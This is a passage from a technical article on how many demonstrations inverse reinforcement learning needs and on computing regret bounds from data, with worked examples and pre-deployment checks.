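2. The Euclidean distance between the estimated and true totals is then at most η/2.
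3. The algorithm searches until its own totals are within η/2 of the estimates. They are then within η of the demonstrator's, and so is the return.

With eight features, γ = 0.9, η = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 9,200 demonstrations. Raising γ to 0.99 increases this to about 920,000.

In practice, far fewer demonstrations can be enough. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features and γ = 0.99. A few demonstrations brought it close to the expert's performance, while the formula requires about 100,000 to guarantee a shortfall of at most 10. In a driving simulator, the algorithm imitated five driving styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, from one two-minute demonstration of each.

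Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that the guarantee keeps the program close to the expert's performance, so it does almost as well "but also almost as badly". Their own algorithm can beat the expert if someone specifies in advance whether each feature is good or bad, because a policy that collects more of every good feature than the expert does is better whatever the weights are. Their sample bound also replaces the factor 2k with 18, which cuts the required number of demonstrations by a factor of about 110 with 1,000 features but slightly raises it with eight.

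### Recovering every compatible reward

Metelli and colleagues study the harder task of estimating the whole feasible reward set. They consider tasks with S states, A actions, H steps and rewards between −1 and 1. To get within ε of the true set with probability 1−δ, any method needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

H³·S·A·(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²

samples. Take a grid of 100 squares with four moves, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Ignoring constants, the formula gives 33 billion. With the constants in the published theorem, the proven minimum is about 7 million. Metelli and colleagues also show that sampling every action equally often achieves the same rate up to logarithmic factors, but their guarantee for that method allows about 3 trillion samples on this grid. The growth rate is therefore well understood, while the actual number is not.

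Each of these samples is a query to a simulator about where an action leads, not a demonstration. The main version of the theorem assumes that the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy. Abbeel and Ng count demonstrations and leave out the data needed to learn how the environment works. So 9,200 and 7 million measure different things, but comparing the two proofs shows why learning the feasible set takes so many samples.

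To match a demonstrator, the learner estimates eight averages along the demonstrator's paths. To recover the feasible set, it must also know where the rejected actions would have led. In one hard case in the proof, almost every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, but one action that the demonstrator never takes is slightly more likely to reach the good state. Avoiding that action makes sense only if it carries a penalty, so the learner has to find it among the others. In another hard case, each action slightly shifts the probabilities of many possible next states, and detecting these shifts accounts for the extra factor of S.

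The grid has 8,000 combinations of state, action and step. If each could lead to any of 100 squares, the learner would have to estimate nearly 800,000 probabilities. An ordinary move reaches only a few neighbouring squares, so a learner given this information could manage with much less data.

Even a reward error of 0.1 allows a regret of 4 on this grid, by the bound 2Hε. Lowering the allowed regret to 1 takes 16 times as many samples. Substituting ε = η/(2H) into the formula makes it grow with H⁵ for an absolute regret and with H³ for a fixed share of the greatest return. The length of the task matters even for a share because a mistake about where an action leads affects all later rewards, and because the environment may behave differently at each step. (This doesn't prove that low regret requires so many samples. Metelli and colleagues leave the lower bound for policy loss open.)

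The compatibility test that Lazzati and colleagues propose, based on the demonstrator's shortfall under each candidate reward, needs less data. When rewards are weighted sums of known features, the number of demonstrations required grows with the number of features, not the number of states. The learner also has to explore the environment, but the bound on exploration for the grid falls by a factor of about 20 if there are only a handful of candidate rewards to test.

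Even with the scale of the rewards fixed, a dangerous reward can pass this test. In an example from their paper, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a bad soup. The true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. A candidate reward instead assigns 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup. Under this candidate, the person's choice falls only 0.01 short of the best one, but a program that maximises it serves the soup, the worst option.

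### The bound for maximum-entropy IRL

Zhu and colleagues give a bound for maximum-entropy IRL. If the behavioural model is right, the policy can come close to the true optimum instead of only matching the demonstrator. The theorem assumes deterministic transitions and treats each demonstration as one run chosen from all possible runs.

Let e be the root-mean-square error in the predicted difference in reward between two runs, over all pairs of possible runs. Ignoring constants, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given e is

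T²·(d + log(1/δ))/e²,

where d is the number of features and T is the number of possible runs. With four actions and ten steps, T is about a million. With d = 8, e = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is then about 10¹⁵ demonstrations. To turn this into a guarantee for the policy, the learner also needs pessimism and good coverage.

The factor T² is probably due more to the proof than to the problem. If the total rewards of all runs stay within a fixed range, the learner should gain about as much information from a demonstration with a million alternatives as from one with a hundred. Zhu and colleagues suggest that splitting each choice into pairwise comparisons could improve the dependence on T. They also give a similar bound for Boltzmann-rational choices of single actions, where the number of actions replaces T. With the same settings, this bound comes to about 18,000 observed choices. But this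 version estimates the values of actions instead of the reward, and how to combine it with pessimism is an open problem.

| Guarantee | What the learner gets | What it counts | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | A return within 1 of the demonstrator's | Demonstrations | 9,200 |
| Metelli and colleagues | Every compatible reward, to within 0.1 | Queries about the environment | At least 7 million |
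| Zhu and colleagues | Reward differences between runs, to within 0.1 on average | Demonstrations | 10¹⁵, ignoring constants |

### Computing a bound from the data in hand

All these formulas set the amount of data in advance and have to cover the worst case. A learner that already has some demonstrations can calculate how much a particular policy would lose under the rewards that those demonstrations leave plausible. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a bound on regret for rewards that are weighted sums of known features:

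1. Treat all weights whose absolute values sum to 1 as equally likely beforehand. Fixing the sum is necessary because multiplying the reward by 100 would also multiply the regret by 100.
2. Update these probabilities using the demonstrations and the Boltzmann-rational model. The result is a posterior distribution, which gives more probability to rewards that explain the demonstrations better. Draw a large sample of rewards from it.
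3. For each sampled reward, calculate the best possible return and the return of the policy under test. The difference is the regret that the policy would have if this reward were the true one.
4. Sort these regrets and take a high quantile, such as the 95th percentile. Then move a few places further up the list to allow for the limited number of draws.

In Brown and Niekum's grid experiments, the settings leave 495 sampled rewards. With the policy's regrets under these rewards sorted from smallest to largest, the 95th percentile is the 471st, and the margin raises the bound to the 478th. We can then be 95% confident that the policy loses no more than the bound under rewards that make up at least 95% of the posterior probability.

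Suppose that, for the robot from the earlier sections, only the goal carries a reward, every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. We want to bound the regret of the policy that always walks. After one clip in which the demonstrator walks, there is an 11% chance that the goal's reward is negative, and the 95th percentile of the regret is 1.02. That percentile falls to 0.06 after two such clips and to zero after three.

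A bound of zero doesn't mean that nothing can go wrong. After three clips, there is still a 3% chance that the goal is harmful, and walking there could lose as much as 9. The quantile ignores how bad the worst few per cent of cases are. (Brown and Niekum's implementation also removes repeated state-action pairs from the data, because the method was sensitive to imbalances between them. Here it would count the three clips as one and leave the bound at 1.02.)

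### How the bounds did in tests

Brown and Niekum generated 200 random grids of 81 squares, with eight types of terrain and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The demonstrations were optimal and 100 steps long. The table compares Brown and Niekum's bounds with one based on Syed and Schapire's theorem, for policies learned with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

| Bound on regret | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | How often the bound held |
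|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, 95th percentile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Posterior, 99th percentile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Based on Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

Brown and Niekum calculate that the older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, the value their bound gives after one. With the stated settings, the formula in their appendix gives about 11,800, and Abbeel and Ng's gives about 10,500. No policy on these grids can lose more than 10, because rewards in different squares differ by at most 1. The older bound is therefore not useful until there are more than 200 demonstrations.

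The 98% result shows that the calculation works, but it provides little evidence about demonstrators who don't fit the model. Brown and Niekum drew the true weights at random from the same distribution that the method assumes, and the demonstrators behaved almost exactly as the model predicts. Under those conditions, a 95th percentile should hold about 95% of the time by definition.

In a second, more informative test, the demonstrators took a random action 20% of the time, and Brown and Niekum varied the assumed β. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds that were tighter than a simple worst-case alternative. At β = 50, the bounds were often below the true regret because the method treated random actions as deliberate choices. Earlier papers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators, so it is easy to set β too high.

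The method can also rank policies from other sources. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum gave it one 100-step demonstration that avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. They compared the method with a worst-case bound equal to the largest difference between the demonstrator's and the policy's totals for any single feature.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Posterior bound |
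|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

Under the worst-case bound, the safe policy ranks as the most dangerous because its choice of lane differs most from the demonstrator's. The posterior bound ranks the policies correctly because the demonstrator's actions make it likely that collisions matter more than lanes. But its values for the first two policies are close, even though one never crashes and the other crashes often. The bound is therefore better evidence of which policy to choose than of whether the chosen policy is safe enough.

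### Deciding when to stop

A robot can recalculate such a bound as demonstrations come in and stop asking for more once the bound is low enough. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops this idea with two definitions of "enough". One sets a limit on normalised regret, and the other requires a given percentage improvement over a baseline policy. The second suits a user who has a working system and wants to know whether to replace it.

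The paper reports that, in simulations with discrete and continuous states, the method accurately detected when the robot had enough demonstrations. Letting the robot ask for demonstrations from specific states reduced the number it needed. In a user study, robots reached the performance users wanted without needing perfect demonstrations or too many of them.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that requests the demonstrations it expects to be most informative about whether the final policy will be good enough. The paper proves a bound on the expected number of demonstrations, which it describes as the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect demonstrators. It also shows that an earlier rule of thumb for requesting whole runs can completely prevent learning.

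Checking after every demonstration gives a stopping rule many chances to stop on a lucky streak. This isn't a problem if the prior and the behavioural model are right, because the posterior already accounts for all the data seen so far. If either is wrong, the rule can stop early with a bound that is much too low.

### What these bounds assume about the demonstrator

The confidence margin in Brown and Niekum's method accounts only for the error from sampling a limited number of rewards, not for mistakes in the behavioural model, the features or the prior.

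The stubborn demonstrator from the first section walks only 40% of the time, which leads a learner that assumes β = 1 to wander forever. The true regret for wandering is 9. With 100 clips, 40 of which show walking, the learner's 95th percentile bound on that regret is about 1. With 1,000 clips in the same proportion, this false bound tightens to zero, and the learner assigns odds of about a billion to one against the goal having a positive reward.

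Missing features cause a similar problem. If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of features by up to ε_R, Syed and Schapire's guarantee loosens by 2ε_R/(1−γ), however many demonstrations the learner has. With γ = 0.9 and ε_R = 0.05, this term equals 1, so a tolerated loss of 1 leaves no room for any other error. The posterior method has no such term because it assigns zero probability to every reward that the features can't express.

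The prior matters most when demonstrations are scarce, which is when these bounds are most attractive. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that a common "uninformative" prior favours some policies over others. This prior gives each state-action pair an independent reward, uniform between −1 and 1.

Suppose the robot can walk to the goal or choose among ten ways of staying on the floor. Before it sees any data, this prior gives walking a 6% chance of being the best policy and each way of staying a 9% chance. The return from walking averages two different rewards, so it is less likely to be extreme than the return from repeating a single action. Brown and Niekum's prior is uniform over feature weights instead, but that doesn't make it neutral between policies either.

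### Checks before deployment

Before relying on a learned reward, a careful user would do the following:

1. Set the tolerated loss before looking at the results, and decide whether it is an absolute amount or a share of the return.
2. Recalculate the bound with several values of β, several priors and at least one model that allows for a systematic habit. If the model of the stubborn demonstrator includes an unknown habit, a goal worth 1 fits the 40% as well as a harmful goal does, and the reassuring bound for wandering disappears.
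3. Test the behavioural model on demonstrations that the learner hasn't used. A poor fit is a clear warning, but a good fit proves little. The wrong model predicts the stubborn demonstrator's 40% perfectly, so it's also worth asking the demonstrator directly whether the goal is good.
4. Look at the sampled rewards under which the policy does worst, and ask someone who knows the task whether any of them could be true. This covers the cases that the quantile ignores.
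5. Calculate the same bound for a policy that copies the demonstrator. If the learned policy behaves very differently and its advantage depends on one value of β, copying is the safer choice.
6. Run the final policy in the environment where it will work, under supervision, and count serious failures.

The last check doesn't depend on any model of the demonstrator. If 300 independent trials produce no serious failure, the user can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% under the same conditions. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no serious failure. Someone has to be able to recognise a failure, which is often easier than writing down a reward. The trials also have to be long enough to expose a policy that keeps putting off the goal, because such a policy may do nothing visibly wrong at any single step.
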